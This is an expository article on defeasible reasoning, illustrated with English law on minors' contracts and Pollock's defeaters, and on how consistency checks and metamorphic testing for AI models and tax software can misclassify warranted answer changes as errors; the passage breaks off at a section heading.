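# Telling AI reasoning errors apart from legitimately defeasible conclusions

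## Why new information can properly reverse a conclusion

People draw most of their conclusions from incomplete information, and they sometimes have to give one up when they learn more. Philosophers and logicians call a conclusion defeasible if the present information justifies it but further information could justify giving it up. This matters for testing AI systems because one common test, the consistency check, compares a system's answers to related inputs with each other instead of with a known truth. When the answers differ, an evaluator has to decide whether the system made a mistake or the new information called for the change.

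### A coat and a sixteen-year-old

A buyer in England signs a contract to pay £120 for a winter coat. The shop delivers the coat, but the buyer does not pay. A signed contract is enforceable, so on these facts the buyer must pay.

Then we learn that the buyer is 16. English law treats people under 18 as minors, and under common (judge-made) law a minor can enforce a contract, but the other party cannot enforce it against the minor. So the buyer does not have to pay. The Law Commission explained in *Minors' Contracts* (1984) that this rule, known as "qualified unenforceability", protects young people from unscrupulous adults and from their own imprudence. Parliament later repealed some Victorian statutes on the subject but kept the rule, and the Lord Chancellor told the House of Lords that the bill was not intended to disturb it (Hansard, 1986).

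The qualification is a set of exceptions for contracts likely to benefit the minor, and the best known covers "necessaries". Section 3 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* defines these as goods suitable to the minor's condition in life and actual requirements at the time of sale and delivery. A minor who has received such goods must pay a reasonable price for them. So if the buyer had no winter coat and this one is ordinary, the buyer must pay after all.

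The conclusion that the buyer must pay was justified, then lost its justification, then regained it, without anyone making a mistake. The earlier facts, that the buyer signed and is 16, stayed true throughout. Information that removes the justification for a conclusion is called a defeater. When something defeats the defeater and the conclusion returns, this is called reinstatement.

A further fact can reverse the conclusion again. If the buyer already has enough coats, this one does not meet an actual requirement, and the duty to pay disappears again. An English court reasoned this way in 1908 about a Cambridge undergraduate who had bought eleven silk waistcoats. They suited a man in his position, but he already had plenty. The rule applies even if the seller could not have known about the existing supply, which the Law Commission thought hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exception.

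A reasonable price may be less than £120, so the conclusion "the buyer must pay for the coat" is restored, but "the buyer owes £120" may not be. Delivery also matters, because the Law Commission found it uncertain whether a minor is liable for necessaries that the seller has not yet supplied. The example applies only to England and Wales, because Parliament removed the words about minors from section 3 for Scotland in 1991.

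Everyday reasoning works the same way. Someone who hears that there is a bird in the next enclosure at the zoo will assume it can fly. If they then see that the label on the enclosure reads "penguin", they will drop that assumption. If a keeper explains that the label belongs to a different enclosure, the assumption becomes reasonable again.

### Monotonic and defeasible reasoning

Deductive logic does not allow this back and forth. It is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* states the property as follows:

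If Γ ⊨ p, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊨ p.

Here Γ and Δ are sets of premises, p is a conclusion, ⊨ means "entails" and ∪ pools the two sets. The formula means that whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. An argument is deductively valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Adding premises can only rule out situations, so it cannot create a counterexample.

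Defeasible support asks for less. On one standard account, a conclusion follows defeasibly when it holds in the most normal of the situations that fit the premises. In the most normal situations where someone has signed for goods, that person is an adult. Add the premise that the buyer is 16 and all of those situations drop out, leaving a different set of normal situations in which the answer may be different. With the symbol |~ for "defeasibly supports", the contract example runs:

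- {signed} |~ must pay
- {signed, aged 16} |~ need not pay
- {signed, aged 16, coat is a necessary} |~ must pay

Each line keeps all the premises of the line above it, but the conclusion changes. No monotonic consequence relation could produce that sequence from consistent premises.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock explains in *Defeasible Reasoning* that nobody can rationally reject the conclusion of a deductive argument without also rejecting one of its premises. But someone who has seen many white swans and concluded that all swans are white can drop that conclusion after seeing a black swan, without doubting any earlier observation.

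The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason for denying the conclusion. It is decisive, but a rebutting defeater need not be. In Pollock's example, an ornithologist called Herbert reports that not all swans are white. Herbert could be mistaken, but his report is still a reason to think the generalisation false. Then Simon, whom the listener knows to be reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the link between Herbert's saying something and its being true, but it is not evidence about the colour of swans, and Herbert may still be right by accident. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater. Because the listener can no longer rely on Herbert's report, the original argument from the white swans is reinstated.

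The distinction affects the right answer after an update, which is any addition, withdrawal or alteration of information between two versions of a question. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting defeater, taken alone, gives no reason to believe anything in particular, so the right response to it may be to stop answering yes without starting to answer no. Evenly matched reasons have a similar effect. In another of Pollock's cases, a reliable person comes into a windowless room and reports rain, then a second, equally reliable person reports none. Pollock advises forming no belief about the weather.

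In the contract example, the buyer's age rebuts the claim for payment. The fact that the coat is a necessary undercuts the argument from age, and section 3 also makes it a reason for payment in its own right. But rebuttal works in both directions, so the signature is equally a reason against releasing the buyer from the debt. The law resolves this conflict by ranking the rule about minors above the general rule about signatures. Many theories generalise this into a principle of specificity, under which the rule with the narrower condition prevails, as a rule about penguins does over a rule about birds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pollock rejected that as a general principle and kept it only for certain statistical inferences. An evaluator therefore cannot always tell from the form of two conflicting rules which one ought to prevail.

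### Hart and the word "unless"

The term "defeasible" came into philosophy from law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used it in a paper for a 1949 meeting of the Aristotelian Society. Manuel Atienza's *Defeasibility and Balancing* traces Hart's use of the term to property law, where a defeasible interest in land was one that certain events would end but that otherwise stayed intact. Hart thought that contract worked the same way. He argued that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures what a contract is, because any such list will be adequate in some cases and not in others. An explanation of the concept must also include the exceptions, introduced by "unless".

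About a decade later, Stephen Toulmin built the same feature into a general model of argument. In his example, a man born in Bermuda is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American. Hart went further in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he wrote that rules can have exceptions "incapable of exhaustive statement" and that a rule that ends with "unless" is still a rule. He gave the example of a promise to visit a friend, which a person may break to look after someone dangerously ill. The promise was still binding, and no one making it would have thought to list that exception.

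### Is the rule just incomplete?

A sceptic can reply that none of this needs a special kind of reasoning, because "Signed contracts are enforceable" is a careless statement of the law. Frederick Schauer, reviewing Luís Duarte d'Almeida's book *Allowing for Exceptions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, shares what he describes as the common view that if a drafter can write the exceptions into the rule, the idea of defeasibility adds little. For the coat, the fuller rule might read, "A person who signs for goods and receives them must pay for them if that person is 18 or over, or if the goods are necessaries." Under this rule, the signature alone doesn't establish that the buyer must pay. Someone who knows only about the signature should ask how old the buyer is, and on this view the confident first answer was premature.

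Juan Carlos Bayón argues in *Why Is Legal Reasoning Defeasible?* (2002) that if all the exceptions to a legal rule can be listed, anyone with complete information about the facts and the law can reach the legal result by ordinary deduction. Defeasibility then comes only from missing information, and it affects what a person is justified in believing but not what is true. For example, whether the buyer owed for the coat was settled on the day of delivery, regardless of what anyone knew at the time.

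Much of this is right. A complete rule applied to complete facts does restore monotonicity, and an evaluator who can supply both can fairly require that irrelevant additions not change the answer. Bayón's distinction between truth and justified belief also usefully explains how an answer can be false without being a reasoning error.

New information can still reverse a judge's conclusion even when the judge reasons deductively. D'Almeida's account of exceptions rests on the burden of proof, under which whoever relies on a rule must show that it applies, and whoever wants to escape it must show the exception. Bayón answers that this, too, is only a further rule, telling judges to order payment if the seller has proved the sale and the buyer has proved no exception. A judge who follows that rule does reason deductively, but "the buyer has proved no exception" can be true on Monday and false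 on Tuesday, when the birth certificate arrives. The deduction then loses a premise, and the judge's answer changes just as it did before. Atienza similarly observes that Bayón is right about the inference that justifies a decision, while Toulmin was describing the process of arguing towards one.

The other reductive proposal is that such generalisations leave out a probability rather than a set of conditions. "Birds fly" would mean that a bird very probably flies. The probability of flight is high given a bird and close to zero given a penguin, and these two statements are consistent, so nobody has to retract anything. This account is attractive for many everyday generalisations, and Pollock himself treats the step from "most A are B" to "this A is a B" as a standard defeasible inference. But his lottery example shows that high probability is not always enough for flat belief. In a fair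 lottery with a million tickets, each ticket is almost certain to lose. If that were enough, one would have to believe of every ticket that it will lose, while also knowing that one of them will win. Pollock concludes that one should believe only that each ticket is very unlikely to win. A theory of probability therefore does not by itself settle when a high probability justifies flat belief.

Some rules don't describe frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird flightless. Legal rules are a clearer example, since a sixteen-year-old is not legally bound to pay for luxuries even if sixteen-year-olds nearly always do pay.

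The complete rule is still hard to write in practice. The version above omits duress, which also prevents a signer from being bound, and adding that exception would leave others out. According to the same encyclopedia, such lists stay unfinished because they become hopelessly cumbersome and because nobody has yet met or imagined some of the exceptions. Aristotle had already made the second point about legislators, who must speak in general terms about matters too varied for any general statement to get entirely right.

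Richard Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, sees a dilemma in covering a rule's exceptions with an "unless" clause. The clause could list every exception, but Hart thought that was impossible. If it amounts to "unless there is a reason not to", the rule is trivial. Holton instead adds a premise called "That's it", which means that no further true rule and facts overturn the verdict. "This is a killing; killing is wrong if that's it; that's it; so this is wrong" is a valid argument, and learning that the killer acted in self-defence makes the third premise false. This elegant repair keeps the logic classical, but a person answering a question can rarely be certain that "that's it" holds, so in practice they assume it until they learn something that overturns the verdict.

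Scholars dispute how far law is open-ended in this way. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was mistaken to think legal rules are necessarily defeasible, and in his review of d'Almeida he says that only some legal systems, at some times, have the power to add new exceptions. That seems a fair limit on Hart's claim. It may be possible to state the rules completely for a board game, or for a tax table with a closed list of reliefs.

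The law on minors' contracts is less tidy. The Law Commission considered putting all of it into a statute but decided against this, mainly because few of the law's defects caused trouble in practice and codification had little support. It also quoted a senior judge who doubted that any restatement of the law could be entirely accurate or complete. The boundary of "necessaries" stayed imprecise. The Commission had also suggested a much simpler rule, under which contracts would bind everyone from the age of 16 and nobody younger. About two thirds of the older minors who responded, and about 60 per cent of the adults who worked closely with that age group, opposed it because they wanted to keep the existing protection, which meant keeping its exceptions too.

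### Four possible results of an update

An update either defeats the existing conclusion or does not, and the system either changes its answer or keeps it, which gives four possible results.

| | The system keeps its conclusion | The system changes its conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **The update leaves the conclusion justified** | Conclusion rightly kept | Unwarranted reversal |
| **The update defeats the conclusion** | Failure to revise | Warranted reversal |

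Suppose a system has answered that the buyer must pay, and is then told that the buyer signed in blue ink. It should keep its answer, and dropping it would be an unwarranted reversal. If it is instead told that the buyer is 16, changing its answer to "need not pay" is a warranted reversal, and staying with "must pay" is a failure to revise. New information can also justify dropping a conclusion without justifying the opposite one. A listener who hears that Herbert is incompetent is right to stop relying on him, but has no warrant to conclude that Herbert's claim is false.

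Reinstatement can hide a mistake. A system that answers "must pay" at all three stages of the coat example is right at the first and last stages, and its answers are consistent, but it failed to revise its conclusion when it was given the buyer's age.

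## Finding out what a consistency check assumes

The law supplied the right answer at each stage of the coat example. Evaluators often have no right answer to compare a system's answer with. Nobody knows the exact value of most chess positions, or who will win an election ten years from now. A consistency check doesn't need the right answers, but it has to assume something about how they relate to each other. If that assumption is false, the check will count correct answers as mistakes.

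### What a violation proves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains how consistency checks can reveal errors when people cannot verify a model's answers one by one. Suppose a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team must do that to win the cup. If it gives 40% for the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although nobody can tell which.

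In general, a check has two parts. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation between the answers. The evaluator claims that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q holds of the true answers, and then requires the same of the model f:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the football example, P is the claim that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is the claim that the first probability is no higher than the second. Q is the check's invariant, the relation that the answers must satisfy.

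If P holds, the true answers satisfy Q. So if P holds and the model's answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is false. This proof doesn't require anyone to know the true answers, but it does require the claim about them to be correct. If Q only looks reasonable, and the true answers sometimes break it, a model that always gives true answers will sometimes break it too.

Small differences in wording can cause this. In one of the paper's example paraphrase pairs, the first question is whether the Cavendish banana's share of exports will fall below half "by 2035", and the second is whether this will happen "before 2035". A fall in March 2035 might count under the first wording but not the second, so the two correct probabilities may differ slightly. Fluri and colleagues reviewed their paraphrases by hand, but acknowledged that they might have missed some that describe different events.

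The framework assumes that every question has a true answer, even if nobody knows it. But an answer can be false and still be the one that the stated facts best support, as with the coat. An evaluator looking for reasoning errors normally needs Q to hold for the best-supported answers.

A check is sound if every violation it reports is a real error, and complete if it catches every error. Fluri and colleagues chose soundness, mainly using "hard" constraints, which always hold, and accepted that they would find fewer faults. This makes sense when there is no answer key, because testers cannot easily identify false alarms. They also suggested relaxing soundness to find more possible faults, provided that people then review them.

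### The chess and forecasting experiments

The researchers tried the method on chess, forecasting and legal decisions, including bail. For chess they used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays at a superhuman level. It rates a position from −1 (the player to move will lose) to 1 (the player to move will win). They took 400,000 positions from a database of games and swapped the two sides' pieces, so that each side had the other's position. This leaves the player to move with the same prospects, so the rating should not change.

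In another test, the researchers generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling rights and rotated or reflected the board. Pawns move in only one direction, and castling depends on where the king and rook started, so rotating or reflecting an ordinary position can change who is winning. Leaving out pawns and castling narrowed P until Q held exactly.

Leela was nearly always consistent on mirrored positions, where its ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%. For rotated and reflected boards the figures were 20.2% and 0.6%, but these aren't directly comparable, because the second test used artificial positions and recorded the largest difference across seven transformations. In the worst examples the researchers illustrated, rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%.

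They also compared Leela's ratings before and after it played its own recommended move. These ratings should match only approximately, because a position becomes less uncertain as the game goes on, so the researchers did not count differences small enough to be explained by this. In one failure far too large to explain that way, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that was a blunder, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it.

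An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

For forecasting, the researchers compiled 380 questions with 1,220 variants, taking most of the questions from an existing dataset, Autocast. They asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, each question several times and took the median answer. They measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it "strong" if it exceeded 0.2. The table gives the share of items with a strong violation.

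| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation (175 pairs) | The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase (104 questions) | Different wordings of a question get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Time trend (50 questions) | Forecasts for successive years move only in the possible direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule (51 sets) | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

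GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except Bayes' rule, which the researchers described as their most complex. Their scale also made that check harder to pass. They took the square root of the difference between the two sides of Bayes' rule, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a strong violation. For negation, the sum of the two probabilities had to differ from 1 by more than 0.2.

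The time-trend check included sports records, and the researchers stated that the men's 100 metres world record cannot go up over time. This invariant is a very reliable regularity but not a logical truth. The record has gone up at least once, when athletics officials struck out Ben Johnson's 1987 time of 9.83 seconds because he had used steroids, which left Carl Lewis's 9.92 as the record. Such cases are much too rare to explain violation rates of 16% and 42%, and a forecaster would seldom have reason to predict one.

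Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some violations could be due to chance. To estimate how many, the researchers repeated the paraphrase test with four identical copies of each question. They concluded that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

They also told GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Improving a model on one check may therefore not improve it on the others.

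### How later models score

These results are from 2023, and developers have long since replaced the models tested. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the forecasting tests to ten checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs built from prediction-platform questions and 52% of pairs built from news articles. The threshold was stricter than the one used for GPT-4, so these rates don't mean that o1-mini was worse. Giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6 was enough to fail.

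Scores on simple checks have since come close to perfect in some settings. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured whether the probabilities a model gave to an event's possible outcomes respected mutual exclusivity and logical implication. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 0.995 on mutual exclusivity and 0.999 on implication, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 0.994 and 0.930.

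Recent models still differ on harder consistency checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models, and nearly all of them passed the simpler checks. A harder check used the law of total probability, which requires the probability of an event to equal the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible case. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 missed by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about two and three percentage points for a probability near 50%. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro missed by 0.27 to 0.35, and their incoherence persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

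The simple failures still occur when a forecaster answers each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, with access to news searches. Its squared error on negation was 0.047, roughly what would result if its forecasts for an event and its negation added up to 1.22. The researchers also trained a second model to compare related forecasts and the reasoning behind them. It reduced the different kinds of inconsistency by 82–90% and made the forecasts more accurate.

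Yuan and colleagues' forecaster gathered evidence separately for each question, so it could find different articles when asked whether a candidate would win than when asked whether the candidate would lose. If the two probabilities add up to 1.22, at least one is wrong, but the model may have reasoned well from each set of articles. Before attributing the error to the model's reasoning, an evaluator would need to give it the same articles for both questions.

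Forecasts can also become perfectly consistent but less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues had an untrained language model reconcile the answers, it removed every violation they measured but made the forecasts about 4% less accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several of their checks by answering 50% to every question.

### Metamorphic testing and tax software

Software engineers were using this method long before language models. They call it metamorphic testing, and Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. Testers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any way to check whether an output is right. For example, few people know the sine of an arbitrary number, but a correct program must give the same result for x and x + 2π. Nobody knows how many pages a search engine should return,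 but adding a keyword to a restrictive search should not produce more of them.

The rule connecting the related inputs to their outputs is called a metamorphic relation, and it has the same form as P implies Q. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines it as a necessary property of the intended function, so a property that correct programs only usually have doesn't qualify.

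*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program for US tax returns. Working out one person's correct tax takes legal and accounting expertise, and paying experts to do it for thousands of test cases would be impractical. The researchers therefore appealed to *stare decisis*, the doctrine that courts should follow earlier decisions, which they took to mean that similar cases must get similar rulings. On this view, a tester can judge a program by comparing its results for similar taxpayers.

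The analogy explains why comparison is a natural way to test legal software, but it does not determine what any particular check should test. A tester cannot work out from the principle of treating like cases alike whether blindness should affect a tax bill, or in which direction. The researchers found this information in official tax forms and publications, with help from legal and tax experts, and used it to write 16 properties for the 2020 tax year.

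One property concerns married couples who file a joint return. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi (2024), in *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software*, put it in words as follows: a person with a disabled spouse must receive tax benefits at least as high as a similar person without one. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

For any two joint filers x and y who are identical except that x's spouse is blind and y's is not, F(x) ≥ F(y).

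Here x and y are two taxpayers, and ≡ means that every other entry on their forms is the same. F is the result of the return, which is negative when money is owed. The 2022 version of the property also covered a spouse aged 65 or over. The researchers generated more than 32,000 test pairs for each version of the software from 2018 to 2021, and none violated the property.

Other properties did expose faults. In 2020, married people who filed separately could not claim the earned income tax credit, which is for people on low and moderate incomes. Entering a claim should therefore not have changed their result, but it did in 16,381 of 19,936 test pairs because the program was not checking eligibility properly.

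The rule changed for 2021, when separate filers could qualify. The researchers changed the invariant from "equal" to "at least as high", and the 2021 software passed every test. If they had kept the old invariant, they could have reported correct results as faults. The formula did not mention the year, so they could not have seen from it alone that it was out of date.

Checking a sound property can also miss a serious fault. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) consider the rule that a higher income never leads to a lower tax. In their example, a single person earning $20,000 owes 10% on the first $11,600 and 12% on the rest, or $2,168. A faulty program that applies 12% to the whole income would calculate $2,400 but still satisfy the rule for every pair of incomes. A tester could catch this fault by comparing how fast the tax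 rises just below and just above $11,600, where the rate should rise from 10% to 12%.

Relations for ordinary language are much harder to state exactly than relations for tax forms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations from earlier research. On average, 18% of the tests produced a violation. They examined 967 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults.

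The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered too much or too little. One transformation meant to introduce a harmless typo turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. In other cases the model gave two different but correct answers, such as "son" and "successor" for the relation between Charles II and Charles I. Cho and colleagues note that when a tester can state and apply a relation exactly, as with x² = (−x)², any false alarm means the relation itself was wrong.

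The failing tests were run nine more times, and 62% failed in most of the ten runs, so chance explained fewer of the failures than one might expect. But rerunning a test does not separate real faults from false alarms, since a badly altered question can produce the same "violation" every time.

### Auditing a check

An evaluator can look for these problems before running a check. The audit has four steps.

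1. **Write the check as P implies Q.** State exactly which inputs the check compares and how their answers must relate. Say whether the right answer means the truth about the world or the conclusion that the stated information best supports.
2. **List what "all else equal" hides.** Note everything that has to stay the same, including the date, the jurisdiction, the meaning of the words and any documents the model can consult. Note also what the first question leaves unstated.
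3. **Search for a true counterexample.** Look for a case in which P holds but the right answers break Q. Exceptions to a rule, changes in the law and amounts at or near zero are good places to start.
4. **Keep, narrow or drop the check.** Keep it if there is a reason why Q must hold. If there are counterexamples, add conditions to P or weaken Q until they disappear, and then search again. If no useful version survives, drop the check.

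Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that a check is sound, so the evaluator also needs an argument for Q. Zheng and colleagues recommend having experts review proposed relations and testing them against specifications and known constraints. They warn that language models can generate plausible but invalid relations, so an evaluator who uses a model to write checks should audit those checks.

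The property about a blind spouse is a sound check. Here P means that two joint returns are identical except for the spouse's blindness, and Q means that the first result is at least as good as the second. "All else equal" covers the other entries on the form, the tax year and the tax rules. The evaluator should use the formula rather than the verbal version, because "disabled" in the verbal version is broader than "blind" in the formula.

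The property is based on the larger standard deduction a couple can claim when one spouse is blind. A larger deduction can lower their taxable income or leave the tax unchanged, but it should not make them worse off. The search for counterexamples should include couples who already owe no tax and couples who itemise their deductions instead of claiming the standard one. Neither group gains from the larger deduction, but they are not counterexamples, because Q allows the two results to be equal.

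They would be counterexamples to a stricter version. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues state a similar property for blind taxpayers. They first describe the blind person's tax as "less than or equal to" the other person's, but their later formula uses "less than". A blind person with no income would violate that formula, because both people would owe nothing. The evaluator should therefore keep "at least as good" in the property, and confirm the property again whenever the tax rules change.

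**An unsound check.** Suppose an evaluator writes a check for legal questions that forbids reversing an answer after a fact is added. P holds when the second question repeats all the facts in the first and adds one more. Q holds when the two answers are the same. The check can seem reasonable because all the earlier facts remain true.

The coat example is a counterexample because P holds and Q fails. The first question leaves out the buyer's age, and adding it contradicts nothing but changes the right answer from "must pay" to "need not pay".

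The check also counts two violations against a system that gives the right answer at all three stages of the example, and none against one that says "must pay" throughout. Training a model to pass this check would therefore teach it to ignore relevant facts.

The check is still a poor test of reasoning even if "right answer" means the truth about this buyer. The evaluator could argue that the check was right to report an error because the buyer was 16 all along, which made the first answer false. But a false answer need not be a reasoning error, and the stubborn system would still pass after answering both questions falsely.

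The tax check avoids the problem of missing facts because both forms are complete. Each form records whether the spouse is blind, so the test changes a known value rather than adding a missing one. An evaluator can narrow the legal check the same way, by supplying complete rules and facts.

Another option is to limit P to additions that have no legal effect, such as the colour of the ink. This still requires a second search for counterexamples, because an agreement might make a signature in black ink a condition of the sale. A third option is to require the answer to change in a particular way. For example, if a question describes an adult buying eleven silk waistcoats and the next version makes the buyer a 16-year-old who already has plenty, the answer should change from "must pay" to "need not pay".

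None of these narrower checks justifies the general ban on reversals, so the evaluator should stop using the ban to measure error. The ban can still help select cases for a person to read, as long as nobody counts a reversal as a mistake before reading it.

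## Classifying the change between two versions of a question

The general ban on reversals failed because it treated an irrelevant change, such as the colour of the ink, the same as a relevant one, such as the age of the buyer. An evaluator has to work out how an update affects the case for the original answer before deciding what a check can require.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced the CheckList method for testing language software, distinguishes invariance tests, in which an edit should leave the answer unchanged, from directional expectation tests, in which the answer should change in a certain way. Defeasible questions add a third possibility, because sometimes nobody can tell how an edit should affect the answer without working the answer out again.

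The table sorts updates to the question "Must the buyer pay for the coat?"

| Update | Example | Effect on the right answer | What a check can require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording or reordering | "The contract bears the buyer's signature" | None | The same answer |
| Irrelevant fact | The buyer signed in blue ink | None | The same answer |
| Supporting fact | A witness saw the buyer sign | The case for payment gets stronger | A direction: no move away from "must pay" |
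| Rebutting defeater | The buyer is 16 | There is now a reason against payment | A direction: no move towards "must pay" |
| Undercutting defeater | The expert who identified the signature was unqualified | A reason for payment is lost, but there is no new reason against it | A direction: no move towards "must pay" |
| Defeater of a defeater | The 16-year-old needed the coat | The earlier conclusion may return | A direction: no move away from "must pay" |
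| Withdrawn support | The shop withdraws its statement that the buyer signed | Depends on the remaining evidence | At most a direction: no move towards "must pay" |
| Change in the burden of proof | The shop must now prove that the buyer was an adult | Matters only if the evidence is inconclusive | A direction: no move in the shop's favour |
| Change of rule, date or jurisdiction | The sale takes place in Scotland | Depends on the law that now applies | Nothing, until someone looks up the law |

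The direction of a change is easiest to check when the possible answers have an order, here "need not pay", "undecided" and "must pay". A supporting fact can leave the answer unchanged or move it towards "must pay", but it should not move it towards "need not pay". Numerical answers can be checked in the same way. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) requires a good measure of causal strength to rise when given a supporting fact and fall when given a defeater.

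A serious weakness of direction checks on yes-or-no answers is that a system that never changes its answer passes, because it never moves in the wrong direction. To catch a failure to revise, the evaluator needs to know the right answer after the update, not just which way the answer might move.

The category also depends on the facts already in the question. "The buyer already has plenty of coats" is irrelevant if the buyer is 40, but it decides the case if the buyer is 16. A sentence can also matter without mentioning the subject of the question. For example, Simon's remark about Herbert's competence affected what to believe about swans.

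### Harmless edits

Rewording a question should leave the answer unchanged because the two versions give the same information. Reordering its sentences usually should too, but some sentences get part of their meaning from their position. If the reports are "Mary moved to the kitchen" and then "Mary moved to the garden", swapping them puts Mary in the kitchen. Swapping names can also change the answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) notes that if two things have an asymmetrical relation, swapping them should reverse the relation a model reports.

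An evaluator needs to know the subject to call a fact irrelevant. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists relevant and irrelevant factors for Chinese criminal cases. Factors that should not affect the decision include the defendant's gender, ethnicity and wealth, the level of the court, and an irrelevant expert's opinion. Factors that should affect it include whether the defendant acted intentionally, how much money was involved, and whether there was self-defence.

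The list suits its purpose, but an evaluator cannot apply it to other areas of law. Wealth can matter in the coat case, because English law defines a minor's necessaries partly by the minor's "condition in life". Even within criminal law, a larger sum changes the charge only if it crosses a threshold.

Chen and colleagues measure how well a model responds to the changes that matter with this formula, in slightly simplified notation:

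Align = the share of cases in which f(τ(x)) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original case, τ(x) is the edited case and f gives the model's answer. The formula counts any change in the answer as a success, so if an edit turns a theft into a fraud and the model's answer changes from theft to robbery, the model gets full credit. The researchers score the correctness of the new answer separately, and an evaluator who uses the formula should do the same.

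Some answers change only because the wording did, and an evaluator can estimate how many. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested whether models' verdicts on human rights cases changed when the researchers swapped the legal authority in the question. As a baseline, they also reworded the questions without changing the authority or the issue. For most of the five models, rewording accounted for well under half of the sensitivity to the swap. The baseline is rough, with only 30 cases per model, but without one an evaluator could mistake instability for a response to the law.

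### Strengthening and weakening updates

Researchers have studied directional updates in a task called defeasible natural language inference. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that is plausible but not certain, and an update. The system has to say whether the update strengthens the hypothesis, making it more likely to be true, or weakens it. For example:

- **Premise:** A woman throws a bowling ball down an alley.
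- **Hypothesis:** She is getting a strike.
- **Update:** The ball falls in the gutter first.

The update is a weakener. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives another example, in which people sitting around a table are probably having a work meeting, until we learn that they are toddlers. The people who wrote the updates were not allowed to contradict the premise, so a weakener must add new information rather than correct the premise.

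These labels describe only the direction of an update's effect. A weakener may make a hypothesis slightly less likely without being a good reason to drop it. To decide whether a reversal was right, an evaluator also needs to judge whether the update was strong enough to justify it.

An update that weakens a hypothesis should still weaken it when reworded. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) tested this in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* with 7,782 rewordings of 1,000 problems, three quarters of which were defeasible inferences. A rewording could add a small detail if it left the correct answer unchanged, fitted the same situation and did not contradict the rest of the problem. For example, "The man saved 10% with a coupon" could replace "The man got a discount" as a reason to think that a customer is smiling.

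Small differences could still make a rewording unusable. For the hypothesis that it is okay to cancel a job interview, the update was that you are too lazy to get out of bed. The researchers rejected a rewording in which you are feeling sick and can't make yourself rise from bed, since illness is a much better excuse. One researcher checked every rewording by hand.

They measured consistency as the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, the formula is:

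P_C = average of θ² + (1 − θ)²

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it gets every wording of 80% of the problems right and every wording of the others wrong, its errors don't depend on wording, and its consistency is 100%. If it gets four out of five wordings right on every problem, its errors probably all depend on wording, and its consistency is only 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%.

RoBERTa, a language model the researchers had trained for the task, got 78–88% of the reworded defeasible problems right, depending on the dataset, with a consistency of 87–92%. A small version of GPT-3 was about as consistent, at 88–91%, but only 51–53% accurate, little better than guessing. Both models are now outdated, but the comparison shows that answers about defeasible inferences can be consistent without being accurate.

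### Exceptions to general statements

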